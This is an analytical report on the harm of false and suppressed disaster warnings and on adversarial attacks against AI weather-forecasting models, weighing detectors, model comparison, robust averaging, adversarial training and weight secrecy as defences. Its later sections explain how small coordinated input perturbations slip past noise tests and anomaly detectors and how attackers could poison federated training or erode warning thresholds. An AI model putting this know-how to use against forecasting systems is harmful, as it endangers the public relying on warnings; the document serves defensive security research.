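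In a survey by DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, residents described looking for more information and watching others search for confirmation before acting, which disaster researchers call "milling". Some had resigned themselves to dying, and some reported symptoms of traumatic stress afterwards. Tulsi Gabbard, a member of Congress from Hawaii, quickly tweeted that the alert was an error, and 16% of the respondents saw her message and shared it, according to Science Focus' *Missile threat?*. Many people also phoned the emergency services and jammed the lines, which made it harder for anyone with a medical emergency to get through.

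Accounts differ on whether people panicked. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC that the alert had caused "widespread panic". University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, which describes the survey, reports that panic was not widespread. The two accounts may use the word differently. "Panic" suggests blind flight, but people who were terrified checked the news and called relatives. The survey evidence is also limited because DeYoung and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and email, and heavy users of those channels were more likely to see the early denials.

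Researchers at UC Irvine (2019) found that many people stayed anxious for days after Hawaii's false missile alert was corrected. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert* adds that some people did not know whether to believe the messages withdrawing the alert. An attacker could exploit this doubt by also taking over the channels people use to check an alert, as happened in Russia in November 2026.

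### The next hours

A false warning can kill if it makes people travel. In September 2005, more than two million people left the Houston area ahead of Hurricane Rita, many of them without an evacuation order. They sat in traffic jams in extreme heat, some for a whole day, and a bus carrying nursing-home residents caught fire near Dallas, killing 23 of them. The hurricane came ashore further east, near the Louisiana border. By most counts the evacuation killed around a hundred people, or roughly 1 in 25,000 of those who left. The storm itself killed fewer people in Texas.

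Nobody had tampered with the forecasts for Rita, but the case shows what could happen if an attacker did. If the forecast landfall were shifted by 150 km, people in a city the storm would miss would take the risks of leaving, and people in the city it would hit might leave too late. People outside the warned area would probably leave too. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (2025) used phone data to track evacuations during the wildfires around Valparaíso, Chile, in February 2024. According to the abstract on The Living Library, phone connections in the warned areas fell by 80% within an hour and a half of the first alerts. Many people also left areas that had received no warning, which could have added to the traffic. Later alerts had less effect, which is weak evidence of declining trust because most of those willing to leave had already gone.

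Volcano warnings can keep people away from home for much longer. In 1976, the authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe moved more than 70,000 people away from La Soufrière for several months, and the major eruption they feared never came. People lose income and schooling during such an evacuation, even if everyone returns safely.

Most false warnings cost much less, but there are many of them. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, or a little under an hour per resident, at an annual cost of $2.7 billion. About three quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms, so if the false ones lasted as long and covered as many people as the true ones, they accounted for about $2 billion of that. The actual cost was probably lower because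 many people carry on as usual during a warning. The weather service has since reduced the cost by warning the area in a storm's path instead of whole counties.

Automatic systems respond even when nobody believes the warning. On 1 August 2016, electrical noise at one seismometer led Japan's meteorological agency to report a magnitude 9.1 earthquake near Tokyo. The agency cancelled the report within seconds and issued no public warning, but some railway operators had already stopped trains. Operators accept such stops because early braking is valuable in a real earthquake. A train travelling at 110 km/h that brakes at 1 metre per second squared slows to 74 km/h in ten seconds and loses more than half of its kinetic energy. A false alarm usually delays passengers by a few minutes, although hard braking can injure people who are standing.

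Software responds to the earthquake messages a railway receives, so an attacker who sends a false one does not have to convince anyone. People might become sceptical after several false alarms, but the software keeps responding, so the same attack could work repeatedly until the operator disconnects the link. No attack of this kind appears to be on record.

### Whether people stop listening

Many forecasters fear a cry-wolf effect, in which people who have experienced false alarms ignore the next real warning. The strongest evidence for it comes from tornado casualties. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether they killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. The study controlled for other factors, including the strength and frequency of tornadoes and how much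 warning people had received. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32% higher. The effect remained when the ratio was calculated over different areas and periods.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no evidence that frequent false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. They surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in the summer of 2016 and matched each respondent to the record of tornado warnings in their county over the previous five years. On average, 87 to 88% of the warnings had been false. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether respondents had acted on a warning. Respondents who believed that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by 0.8% for each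 percentage point in the share they perceived as false.

Lim and colleagues also summarise other studies, with mixed results:

| Study | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | deaths and injuries in tornadoes, 1986–2004 | more of both where more warnings had been false |
| Trainor and colleagues, 2015 | survey of 804 people in counties with warnings in 2008–2010 | less protective action where more warnings had been false |
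| Ripberger and colleagues, 2015 | trust in the weather service and intention to respond | both lower after false alarms and after missed tornadoes |
| Lindell and colleagues, 2016 | expected sheltering and earlier experience of false alarms | slightly less sheltering, not statistically significant |
| Jauernic and van den Broeke, 2017 | sheltering and perceived false alarm ratio | less sheltering among people who perceived more false alarms |
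| Lim and colleagues | reported action in 2016, actual and perceived ratio | no effect of the actual ratio; slightly more action with a higher perceived ratio |

Lim and colleagues disagree with Simmons and Sutter by more than a small sample can explain. Lim and colleagues' published odds ratios and p-values imply that a false alarm ratio one standard deviation higher changed the odds of acting by between −4% and +24% in two of their surveys, and by between −8% and +18% in the other two. These ranges make a strong cry-wolf effect unlikely. Suppose that half of the people in a tornado's path take shelter, and that sheltering cuts their risk of dying by 80%. For deaths to rise by 12%, Simmons and Sutter's lowest estimate, the share who shelter would have to fall from 50% to 41%. That would lower the odds of sheltering by 30%, which is far outside either range.

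But the two teams measured different behaviour. Lim and colleagues asked whether people had taken physical action, such as going to a safe place or collecting supplies, but not how quickly. In the same surveys, 55% said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Someone who checks the radar for five minutes and then goes to the basement counts as having taken action, but the delay can be fatal. False alarms could therefore increase deaths by slowing people's response, even if the same number say they responded.

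People may also misremember what they did. Deaths are easier to count, but casualty records do not show why someone died. Places with many false alarms may differ in ways Simmons and Sutter could not fully account for, such as weaker buildings or poor radar coverage. By 2016, many people could also check a warning on their phones, which was rare during most of the period the economists studied.

The counties that Lim and colleagues examined may also have been too similar to show an effect. Nearly a third of the respondents lived where every warning had been false, and hardly any lived where most had been true. An average county had about 13 warnings in five years, so a false-alarm ratio of 80% would mean two or three real tornadoes, and a ratio of 95% would mean one or none. Residents could easily miss that difference. On average, respondents estimated the ratio at 39%, less than half the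 true figure, and their estimates were unrelated to their own counties' records.

The link between perceived false alarms and taking action probably arises because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and are also more likely to respond. The survey also contains signs of a cry-wolf effect, since 868 people said they had not acted because previous experience suggested they were not in danger. Lim and colleagues give this as 21% of those who took no action, but 868 is 21% of nearly the whole sample, so the share among those who took no action must be higher.

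A moderate cry-wolf effect seems likely for tornadoes, but one forged warning would add little to it. In a county with 11 false alarms among 13 warnings, one more would raise the false-alarm rate from 85% to 86%. Even if Simmons and Sutter are right, this rise would increase deaths in later tornadoes by only 1 or 2%. An attacker who wanted people to ignore warnings would have to cause many false alarms, and each one would give investigators another chance to find him.

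This conclusion may not apply to systems that seldom raise false alarms. People who have received only true earthquake alerts could react more strongly to the first false one, or forgive it as an exception. Researchers could test this by comparing how people who did and did not receive the false alerts in Nevada and Brazil respond to the next real warning, but no such study appears to have been published yet. In Hawaii, respondents were more likely to trust future tsunami warnings than future missile warnings, according to the University of Georgia, so a false alarm may mostly damage trust in warnings about the same type of danger.

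People can also tire of true alerts. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, analysed more than 3,000 air raid alerts between March and September 2022, using location data from 17 million mobile devices. At first, people moved quickly after an alert, but by July the response was much weaker. People were not going underground instead, because the drop in phone altitude that followed the early alerts had almost disappeared. Nor had they switched to sheltering behind two walls indoors, because the response had faded just as much among people who were away from home.

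Van Dijcke and colleagues found that the response weakened even where alerts were more informative, which suggests that people had not simply learned to ignore unreliable ones. The response faded fastest where people had recently spent the most time under alert. An attacker could therefore add to fatigue by making real alerts last longer. The fatigue may be reversible, since the response was nearly twice as strong on days when the government sent an additional nationwide warning.

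### Why hiding an event is usually deadlier

Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that people's responses to alerts in Ukraine prevented 35 to 45% of the civilian casualties that would otherwise have occurred. They also estimate that 8 to 15% of the casualties in the later months could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at the beginning. Both estimates depend on assumptions about how movement reduces casualties, but they suggest that silencing the alerts would have caused more casualties than alert fatigue did.

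Weather forecasts save lives in less dramatic ways. The economists Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, compared the US weather service's temperature forecasts for the next day with all deaths in the continental United States from 2005 to 2017. They looked at days with the same actual temperature but different forecast errors, and counted deaths over six days to include delayed effects. Converted to a population of 10 million, their results are as follows:

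| Forecast average temperature for the day | Extra deaths if the forecast is 1 °C too cool | Extra deaths if the forecast is 1 °C too warm |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 °C | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0–15 °C | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 15–30 °C | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| above 30 °C | 7.3 | 0.2 |

Forecasts that made the weather seem milder than it was led to more deaths, presumably because people took fewer precautions. On the hottest days, the harmful forecasts were those that were too cool, while those that were too hot had no measurable effect. In freezing weather the pattern reversed, and forecasts that were too warm were the harmful ones. An unnecessarily alarming forecast might lead someone to stay indoors for an afternoon, which is rarely fatal.

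If an attacker made the forecast for a region of 10 million people 2 °C too cool on one of the hottest days, the table implies about 15 additional deaths, though statistical uncertainty puts the plausible range at about 3 to 26. The estimate comes from honest errors, which average out over time, and the result for hot days was weaker when Shrader and colleagues fitted a smooth curve instead of two straight lines. Extreme heat warnings explained little of the effect, which suggests that people respond to the routine forecast. A manipulated forecast could therefore cause deaths without crossing a warning threshold. Someone who altered forecasts slightly to profit from energy prices might also cause deaths unintentionally.

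How weather services choose their thresholds also suggests that missed events do more harm. Let C be the harm that an unnecessary warning causes, B the harm that a warning prevents when the event does happen, and p the chance that it will happen. Issuing the warning does more good than harm if

p × B > C, or p > C / B.

About one in four US tornado warnings is followed by a tornado, so the least certain warnings are right at most a quarter of the time. If the weather service sets its threshold for issuing warnings sensibly, even those are worth issuing. By that reckoning, a cyberattack that conceals a tornado does at least four times as much harm as one that fakes a tornado in the same place.

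A false alarm can do more harm than a missed warning when it reaches far more people than the real event would. For example, a false evacuation order for a large city could kill more people than a tornado in open country whose warning was suppressed. Attackers can also send a false alarm at any time, whereas they have to wait for a real hazard before they can suppress a warning.

Missed events may also damage trust more than false alarms do. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that later reviewers judged the Guadeloupe evacuation justified, although no major eruption followed. But people still criticise the failures to warn before the eruptions of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985, Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019. Mudflows at Nevado del Ruiz killed more than 20,000 people. An attacker who wants to discredit a warning service might therefore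 do more damage by hiding one disaster than by causing several false alarms.

### From a false alarm to a missed event

A false alarm could make a later disaster deadlier by changing how the public or the operators behave. The effect on the public is probably the smaller of the two. Suppose a flood warning would save 100 lives if everyone acted on it, and 70% of people normally do. If a recent false alarm lowers that to 65%, the next flood kills five more people. A flood seldom follows an accidental false alarm before people have forgotten it, but an attacker can wait to cause one until heavy rain is already forecast. Even so, an attacker who can block the real warning would do far more harm that way, because the flood would then kill 70 more people than it would with a normal response.

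False alarms might even protect some people if the system later misses an event. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* discusses experiments with collision alarms in cars. In several, drivers paid less attention to alarms that were often false, while in others frequent false alarms made no difference. In one experiment, drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable alarm coped better when it failed to sound, because they had kept watching the road. Someone who distrusts flood alerts may likewise watch the river, but people cannot watch for an earthquake in the same way.

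Operators can turn a false alarm into a missed event by shutting down all or part of a warning system. After the accidental Nevada alert, ShakeAlert's operators temporarily disconnected some stations there, and after its own accidental false alarm in 2025, Google switched off earthquake alerts throughout Brazil. Both were reasonable precautions against another false alarm, but they also reduced the chance of a timely real warning. The hijackings of 2026 had the same effect, because the operators in Brazil and Ukraine shut down their own alert services. No known disaster occurred in Brazil during the shutdown, but an attacker who could predict that response could send a false alert just before a real flood.

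Operators may also respond by demanding stronger evidence before they issue a warning. US tornado forecasters have already done this because of ordinary false alarms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017), the forecasters' skill had not changed in recent years, but they had adopted "a higher threshold for warning", so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit because he and Sutter had linked them to deaths. Yet their 2009 paper had concluded that fewer false alarms and longer warning times were about equally valuable, so giving up one for the other would not reduce casualties.

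An attacker could try to exploit operators' caution about false alarms by feeding false readings into a system until they raise the warning threshold, then waiting for a real event that falls just below it. The attacker would not need to tamper with the data on the day of the disaster. The attack would take months, and the operators might find the false readings first. There is no evidence that anyone has tried it.

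### When the warning goes to a commander

False alarms are most dangerous in missile warning, where the people who receive them can retaliate. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Investigators later traced the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, so this too was an accident.

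The false missile warning in Hawaii went to the public, who could not launch anything in response. If Soviet leaders had believed the 1983 alarm, they might have fired missiles that they could not recall after learning of the error. A false warning of nuclear attack may therefore be worse than a missed one, although the reverse is usually true for other warnings. A country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate after an attack that its satellites missed, so its leaders have a reason to wait for confirmation. If they believe a false alarm, they could start a nuclear war.

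## Detecting corrupted data and hardening the models

A weather centre that suspects a corrupted forecast has to check, as Petrov did in 1983, whether the data look as they should and whether an independent source agrees. Both checks are harder when an attacker has calculated the smallest change needed to corrupt the forecast. Some defences therefore try to limit the harm from undetected false data.

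### Testing the input for extra noise

Ordinary quality control checks each reading separately. The GenCast attack adds too little noise at any one point to exceed the quality-control limits, but it alters millions of points, so a test of the total noise might reveal it. Imgrund and colleagues calculated how well such a test would work.

Let r_i be the difference between the estimated and the true value at point i, and σ_b the background error. For clean data, the sum

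T = (r_1² + r_2² + … + r_N²) / σ_b²

follows a chi-square distribution. For large N, it lies close to N, with a standard deviation of √(2N). Extra noise raises the sum, and the test gives an alarm if T is higher than chance would plausibly produce.

For each attack, the team estimated the smallest amount of noise that would make GenCast forecast extreme weather, and then how often the test would notice that amount:

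| Attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The test catches most of the older attacks, because they need more noise to reach the same result, but it misses nearly all of the new ones. This is despite the calculation favouring the defender, since it assumes that the background error accounts for all natural noise, never changes, and has a size the defender knows exactly. A real centre could not calculate r_i at all, because it does not know the true state of the atmosphere. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence.

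The low percentages do not prove this, because they also depend on how strict the test was. A test for extra noise flags tampered data at least as often as clean data, so one that flags 0.20% of the rain forgeries flags at most 0.20% of clean inputs. A centre that tolerated more false alerts would catch more attacks. With five million independent values, the chance scatter in the estimated variance is √(2/5,000,000), or 0.063%. A noise increase of 0.08%, enough for extreme wind or heat, raises the variance by 0.16%, which is 2.5 times the scatter. A test that wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs would catch nearly 60% of such attacks.

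But errors at neighbouring points in the atmosphere are correlated. If the five million values carry only as much information as 50,000 independent ones, the scatter grows to 0.63%, and the same test becomes almost useless, catching about 2% of attacks while still flagging 1% of clean inputs. The centre would also have to know the normal variance, which changes with the season and the weather, to within 0.16%. These are better reasons for the team's pessimism than the 3% in the table.

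Mahendran and colleagues suggest monitoring the data with general tests for a change in distribution. One of these, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between the share of readings below any given value and the share expected. A noise increase of 0.08% produces a gap of about 0.02 percentage points, but chance alone produces a gap of more than 0.06 points in one of every 20 samples of five million readings. This test is therefore even less sensitive to the GenCast attack than the variance test. It is better suited to finding a broken data feed or a crude forgery.

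Mahendran and colleagues accept that some attacks could evade monitoring, but argue that it still limits what an attacker can do. The results for AdvDM and DP-Attacker support this argument, since an attacker targeting a monitored centre would have to use a better method or settle for a less extreme forecast. Even the new attack would be conspicuous at full strength, because a noise increase of 0.25% raises the variance by 0.5%, nearly eight times the scatter in the ideal case.

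### A detector trained on known attacks

A detector can also learn what normal weather maps look like. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* tests one that uses principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for 95% of the variation in a set of clean maps. The detector then approximates each new map using only these patterns. The error is small for a normal map but large for one with features that never occurred in the clean data.

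The detector does this for 11 groups of variables, such as pressure or wind at a particular height, divides each error by its usual size, and averages the results. Clean inputs scored 0.825 on average. Inputs altered by ALA scored 165, and the detector caught every one of them. Inputs altered by Cyc-Attack averaged only 1.12, below the loosest alarm threshold of 1.156.

The team then gave more weight to the variables in which Cyc-Attack leaves the clearest traces. If a_v measures how much the attack raises the error in group v, relative to that group's natural scatter, the new weight is

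w_v = ½ × 1/11 + ½ × a_v / (a_1 + … + a_11).

If all the traces were in one group, its weight would rise from 9% to 55%. To avoid testing the detector on attacks it had learned from, the team took ten cyclones, calculated the weights from nine, tested the detector on the tenth, and repeated this for each cyclone. They set the thresholds so that 95, 98 or 99% of clean inputs from a separate set of storms fell below them:

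| Clean inputs below the threshold | Caught with equal weights | Caught with learned weights | 95% confidence interval for learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 44–97% |
| 98% | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |
| 99% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |

The improvement is probably real, because at the middle threshold at least six of the ten cases changed from missed to caught. Its size is uncertain, because a detector that catches seven of ten attacks might catch anywhere from a third to nine tenths of the next hundred.

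The reported false positive rate of 0% is much weaker evidence. A detector that wrongly flags 26% of clean inputs still has a 5% chance of flagging none of ten, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the team would have needed about 300 clean inputs without a false alert. The thresholds give a better estimate, because they are designed so that about 5%, 2% or 1% of clean inputs should exceed them. A detector with a 2% false positive rate would flag none of ten clean inputs 82% of the time. At a centre that runs its model four times a day, that rate would mean a false alert about every 12 days.

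The strictest threshold halves the expected number of false alerts, but the detector then misses every attack. The scores of the altered inputs evidently lie close together, just above the level the detector flags as unusual. A slightly more careful attacker might also keep the scores below the middle threshold.

An attacker who knew about the detector could include its score in the optimisation or move the changes to variables with little weight, but Cyc-Attack did neither. The team claims only that the detector recognises new attacks of the same type. It may do no better than before against an attack such as FABLE, which keeps the altered data close to the original in a different way.

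### Why most tamper alerts would be false

Attacks on weather data are probably far rarer than the storms that weather services warn about, so the problem of rare events is even worse for a tamper detector than for a hazard detector. Suppose that an attack happens on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. A detector that catches 70% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean days will produce, over those 10,000 days,

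0.7 true alerts and 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false ones.

Only one in 144 of the detector's alerts, or 0.7%, is real. Even so, this detector is more accurate than the one in the Cyc-Attack experiment, which caught 70% of attacks with a false positive rate of about 2%. At those rates, about one alert in 290 is real. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could give only one false alert in roughly 14,000 days.

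A second test with the same rates would help if its errors were independent of the first test's errors. In 10,000 days, the two tests would then agree in flagging 0.49 attacks and one clean day on average, so about a third of the joint alerts would be real. But Imgrund and colleagues point out that extreme weather is anomalous by definition. An unusual storm could set off both tests, much as one communications fault triggered three seismic stations in Nevada. The false alerts would then come when forecasters most need to rely on their data.

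An alert that is right once in 144 times can still be useful if the response is quick. The centre could leave out the suspicious source, estimate the state of the atmosphere again and rerun the AI model, which takes minutes. If the storm remained in the forecast, forecasters would have lost little time. Withholding a warning because of such an alert would be a mistake, since the data would be genuine 143 times out of 144. An attacker might also set off the detector to make forecasters distrust a correct forecast.

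### Comparing models

Forecasters can check an AI model's forecast against one from a physics-based model. Running the physics-based model only when the AI model predicts something extreme would take the least computing, but Imgrund and colleagues point out that this would miss an attack that hides a storm, because a calm forecast would not prompt a check. Centres that run both kinds of model routinely, as ECMWF and NOAA do, can compare every forecast, including the calm ones.

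The team's other objection is harder to answer. AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones, so a disagreement between the two does not show which is wrong, let alone that someone has interfered. If they disagreed about an extreme event on 5% of days without an attack, there would be about 500 such disagreements for each attack in the example above.

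A centre therefore has to decide in advance what to do when the models disagree. If it warns whenever either model shows a dangerous storm, an attacker who can manipulate only the AI model can fake a storm but cannot hide a real one. Requiring both models to agree would prevent the fake but let the attacker suppress a real warning. Since a missed storm usually does more harm than a false alarm, warning when either model shows danger is the safer rule for most weather hazards, although the public will then receive the ordinary false alarms of both models.

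Combining forecasts in an ensemble has a similar effect. Suppose an attack reverses the result in all 31 AI members of NOAA's ensemble and in none of the 31 physics-based ones. Half of the forecasts would then show a storm, whether the attack was hiding a real one or creating a fake one. A service that warns at a probability of 25% would issue a warning in both cases, so the ensemble would protect it against a missed storm but not against a false alarm.

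Running the same model more times offers much less protection, because the GenCast attack works for many random draws of noise. Starting each run from a slightly different estimate does not help much. FourCastNet tolerates random noise in its input but not the smaller changes that Arif and colleagues designed. If the attack's effect is roughly a sum, as described earlier, a coordinated change of 0.07 background errors in one variable moves the forecast about 0.07 × 255 ≈ 18 times as far as random noise of a full background error. All members of the ensemble would shift together, and forecasters might wrongly take their agreement as a sign that the forecast is reliable.

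Mahendran and colleagues expect more from combining different models. Even if a change small enough to pass as noise can fool one model, there may be none that fools them all. The Japanese rerun of the GenCast attack gives this idea limited support, since the changes designed for GenCast worked less well on GraphCast. But an attacker who optimised against several models at once might do better.

### Checking the physics

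The variables in a weather map depend on one another, so an attacker who changes only one of them can create a physically impossible state. In the worldwide attack by Arif and colleagues, for example, the temperature near the ground was off by an estimated 16 °C at a typical point. Temperature normally falls by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height. If air at the surface is 16 °C too warm and air 1.5 kilometres above it is unchanged, the fall steepens by more than 10 °C per kilometre. Air this unstable overturns quickly, so a centre could detect the tampering by comparing the two temperatures.

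Smaller changes are much harder to find this way. The height difference between two pressure levels depends on the average temperature of the air between them, because warm air expands:

Δz = (R/g) × ln(p_1/p_2) × ΔT,

where R is the gas constant for air and g the acceleration due to gravity. Between 1,000 and 500 hPa, this comes to about 20 metres for each degree. The largest change in the GenCast attack, about 0.07 °C for a background error of 1 °C, would therefore create a mismatch of 1.4 metres in a layer some 5,500 metres thick. Imgrund and colleagues note that genuine observations do not satisfy the physical relationships exactly either, because instruments make errors.

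They still consider such checks promising, because their attack did not have to obey strict physical relationships. An attacker could add these relationships as constraints, but would then have fewer changes to choose from and might need more noise. Data assimilation may also smooth away the inconsistencies that would have revealed the false readings, so a centre would probably learn more by checking the raw observations.

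### Averages that limit a false reading

A centre can also combine its sources in a way that limits each one's influence. For example, ten thermometers might measure the same temperature of 20 °C, with a typical error of 1 °C. If an attacker makes three of them read 30 °C, the average rises by 3 °C, but the median, the middle value, rises by only about 0.55 °C. Raising the false readings further does not change the median.

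The protection disappears if the attacker makes smaller changes. If the three thermometers read 21.5 °C, the average rises by 0.45 °C and the median still rises by about 0.55 °C. *FAT* (2020) exploits the same weakness in a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the highest and lowest values. The attacker submits values 1.5 standard deviations from the average, where genuine values also occur, so the method sometimes keeps the false values and discards genuine ones that are further out.

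*FAT* and the other experiments on this defence come from federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model by sending weight updates to a server that combines them. Both this and combining weather observations involve contributions from sources that cannot be fully trusted, though weight updates and observations are different kinds of data. How well the defence works depends heavily on how many participants are dishonest. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), five of ten participants trained on deliberately mislabelled pictures of handwritten digits. The joint model's accuracy fell from 98% to 37% with a plain average, 35% with a trimmed mean and 41% with a median. *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks* (2022) found the median and the trimmed mean reasonably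 robust in many tests, but worse than plain averaging on one set of brain scans when half of the participants were under attack.

Attackers who coordinate pose a separate danger. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested the methods on models that predict when an engine will fail. Against coordinated false updates, the trimmed mean and the median both failed, with a typical error of 87. Krum, which compares complete updates instead of examining each number separately, kept the error to 32. It also cut a backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to 16%, but made the models somewhat less accurate. A weather centre could similarly judge all of a satellite's readings together, because a pattern can be suspicious even if each reading is plausible.

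Satellite operators are better placed than the participants in these experiments, because one compromised satellite makes up far less than half of the sources. If 100 independent instruments measured the same temperature with a typical error of 1 °C, one corrupted instrument could shift their median by at most about 0.013 °C, less than the 0.04 °C that the GenCast attack needs for extreme heat. With ten instruments, the limit is about 0.14 °C, which is more than enough for the attack. Keeping the shift below 0.04 °C would take just over 30 independent instruments. Real satellites measure different things at different times, so many places will have fewer than that. Phone networks have plenty of sources, but simulated phones could outnumber the real ones.

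Robust averaging can also discard accurate readings during genuine storms. If only one station is in the core of a small, violent storm, its correct reading will differ from those of all its neighbours. A method that ignores outliers would discard that reading, the most important one, just as Alsalem's filter discarded real extremes in air pollution.

A centre could instead use only data from operators it trusts. Imgrund and colleagues recommend this for military and space operations, and accept that forecasts would become less accurate. The loss depends on which operators the centre excludes. They count 66 American, European and Chinese satellites. A European centre would lose three of these by excluding China's, but 52 by using only Europe's. An intruder might still have compromised a trusted satellite without its operator noticing.

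### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training aims to make the model itself less sensitive. During training, the developers repeatedly attack their own model and teach it to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, they look for weights θ that

minimise the average of max L( f_θ(X + δ), Y ) over all changes δ no larger than ε,

where X is the input, Y the weather that actually followed and L the error of the forecast. The inner maximum stands for the worst small change that an attacker could make.

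Finding that worst change for every training example takes a lot of computation. GenCast's developers trained it on one noise-removal step at a time, while the attack on a two-day forecast takes 50 rounds of eight steps, so each altered example would need about 400 passes through the network instead of one. Developers could use fewer rounds, but they would then be training the model against a weaker attack. Imgrund and colleagues think the method would probably require too much computation for the best weather models or reduce their accuracy.

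Mahendran and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Adversarial training works well for a camera that has to recognise people, because a person wearing a confusing T-shirt print is still a person. But a small change in today's weather can decide whether a storm develops. A model trained to give the same forecast for two slightly different starting states would learn to ignore differences that matter. It would also tend to produce smoother, less confident forecasts, and AI models already blur storms.

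They would make an exception when a model reacts strongly to a change that should have little effect. The GenCast attack may be such a case, because Ueyama and colleagues suspect that it exploits flaws in the model. Researchers could test this by running a physics-based model from the same altered state. If that model also produced the storm, the sensitivity would probably be real and developers should preserve it. If it did not, the sensitivity would be an error that developers should train the model to correct. Without this experiment, nobody can say how much adversarial training would reduce the model's accuracy.

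Training that only partly works could still help, because attacks that need more noise are easier to detect. If training raised the noise increase needed for an extreme-heat attack from 0.08% to 0.16%, the variance test would catch more than 99% of attacks, up from nearly 60%, in the ideal case of five million independent values. With 50,000 independent values, however, it would catch just over 3% even after this training.

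Developers should at least test their models against designed attacks before using them, as Imgrund and colleagues recommend. Testing with random noise is not a substitute, as FourCastNet shows. Arif and colleagues hope for formal verification, a mathematical proof that no change to the input data below a certain size can move the forecast beyond a certain limit. No such proof exists yet for a weather model. Such a proof would have to allow for the atmosphere's real sensitivity to small changes, so the limit it guaranteed might be too wide to rule out a false hurricane.

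### Keeping the weights secret

All the attacks on weather models described so far relied on a model's weights, so withholding the weights would deprive attackers of the most convenient way to design an attack. Trial and error on the real system would be far too slow. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that without the weights, an attacker would need a universal perturbation, one that works for many different weather situations. Nobody has demonstrated one for these models.

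Keeping models secret would now give only limited protection, however, because several leading models are already public and an attack designed for one partly works on another. A centre could publish each version only after replacing it, but successive versions trained on the same data probably share many weaknesses.

Withholding model weights would harm people who have no wish to attack anything. Mahendran and colleagues describe openness as a guiding principle of weather forecasting, because it lets outsiders find errors, improve the models and build services on them. Small weather services that cannot afford to train a model rely on downloading one. Security researchers need access too. Imgrund, Deng, Arif and their colleagues could examine these models only because the weights were available. If a centre withheld them, independent researchers could not look for weaknesses, but a state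 that had stolen a copy could.

Mahendran and colleagues add that an attacker who has the model's weights still has to break into a data source. On balance, keeping the model secret seems a poor choice for a weather centre. Publishing the model but keeping the tamper detector's settings private would make more sense, since an attacker who doesn't know the settings can't easily optimise against them, and few outsiders need them.

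### Whether to wait

Imgrund and colleagues argue that weather services should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust their data sources. They base this on the limits of detection and cross-checking, the lack of provably robust weather models, and the partly conflicting political interests of satellite operators.

Mahendran and colleagues see the attacks as a risk to manage while the models are in use. Nobody has observed such an attack on an operational system, and carrying one out would require expertise, sustained effort and access to protected data. They recommend several layers of defence, including controlled access, encrypted satellite data, monitoring and regular simulated attacks by a team of testers. ECMWF already divides its data centre into security zones. The EU's AI Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting, so the researchers propose that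 weather services adopt voluntary codes of conduct on cybersecurity and human oversight.

Mahendran and colleagues concede that an attacker could evade monitoring and that adversarial training may not be practical, so they rely mainly on protecting the data. Imgrund and colleagues reach a different conclusion but also require that the data be protected. The two groups disagree about what to do while that protection is incomplete. Taken literally, the demand for fully trusted sources would postpone AI forecasting indefinitely, because no centre can vouch for every foreign satellite.

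The absence of known attacks is only weak evidence, because ECMWF's AI model has been in operation only since February 2025 and a small manipulation could pass for an ordinary forecast error. Even if every attack had been noticed, two years without one would be compatible with a rate of up to 1.5 a year. The white paper also reflects an early stage of the research, since its final draft dates from September 2025, before WAAPO and Cyc-Attack, and later versions contain only minor changes. Two ECMWF employees reviewed it, but it does not represent the centre's official view.

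Security zones make it harder to edit a finished forecast, which is the simplest way to manipulate one, but they do little against false readings that arrive through the proper channel from a legitimate satellite operator. However, nobody has tested whether false readings from one satellite would survive assimilation, and the argument for delay depends on the answer.

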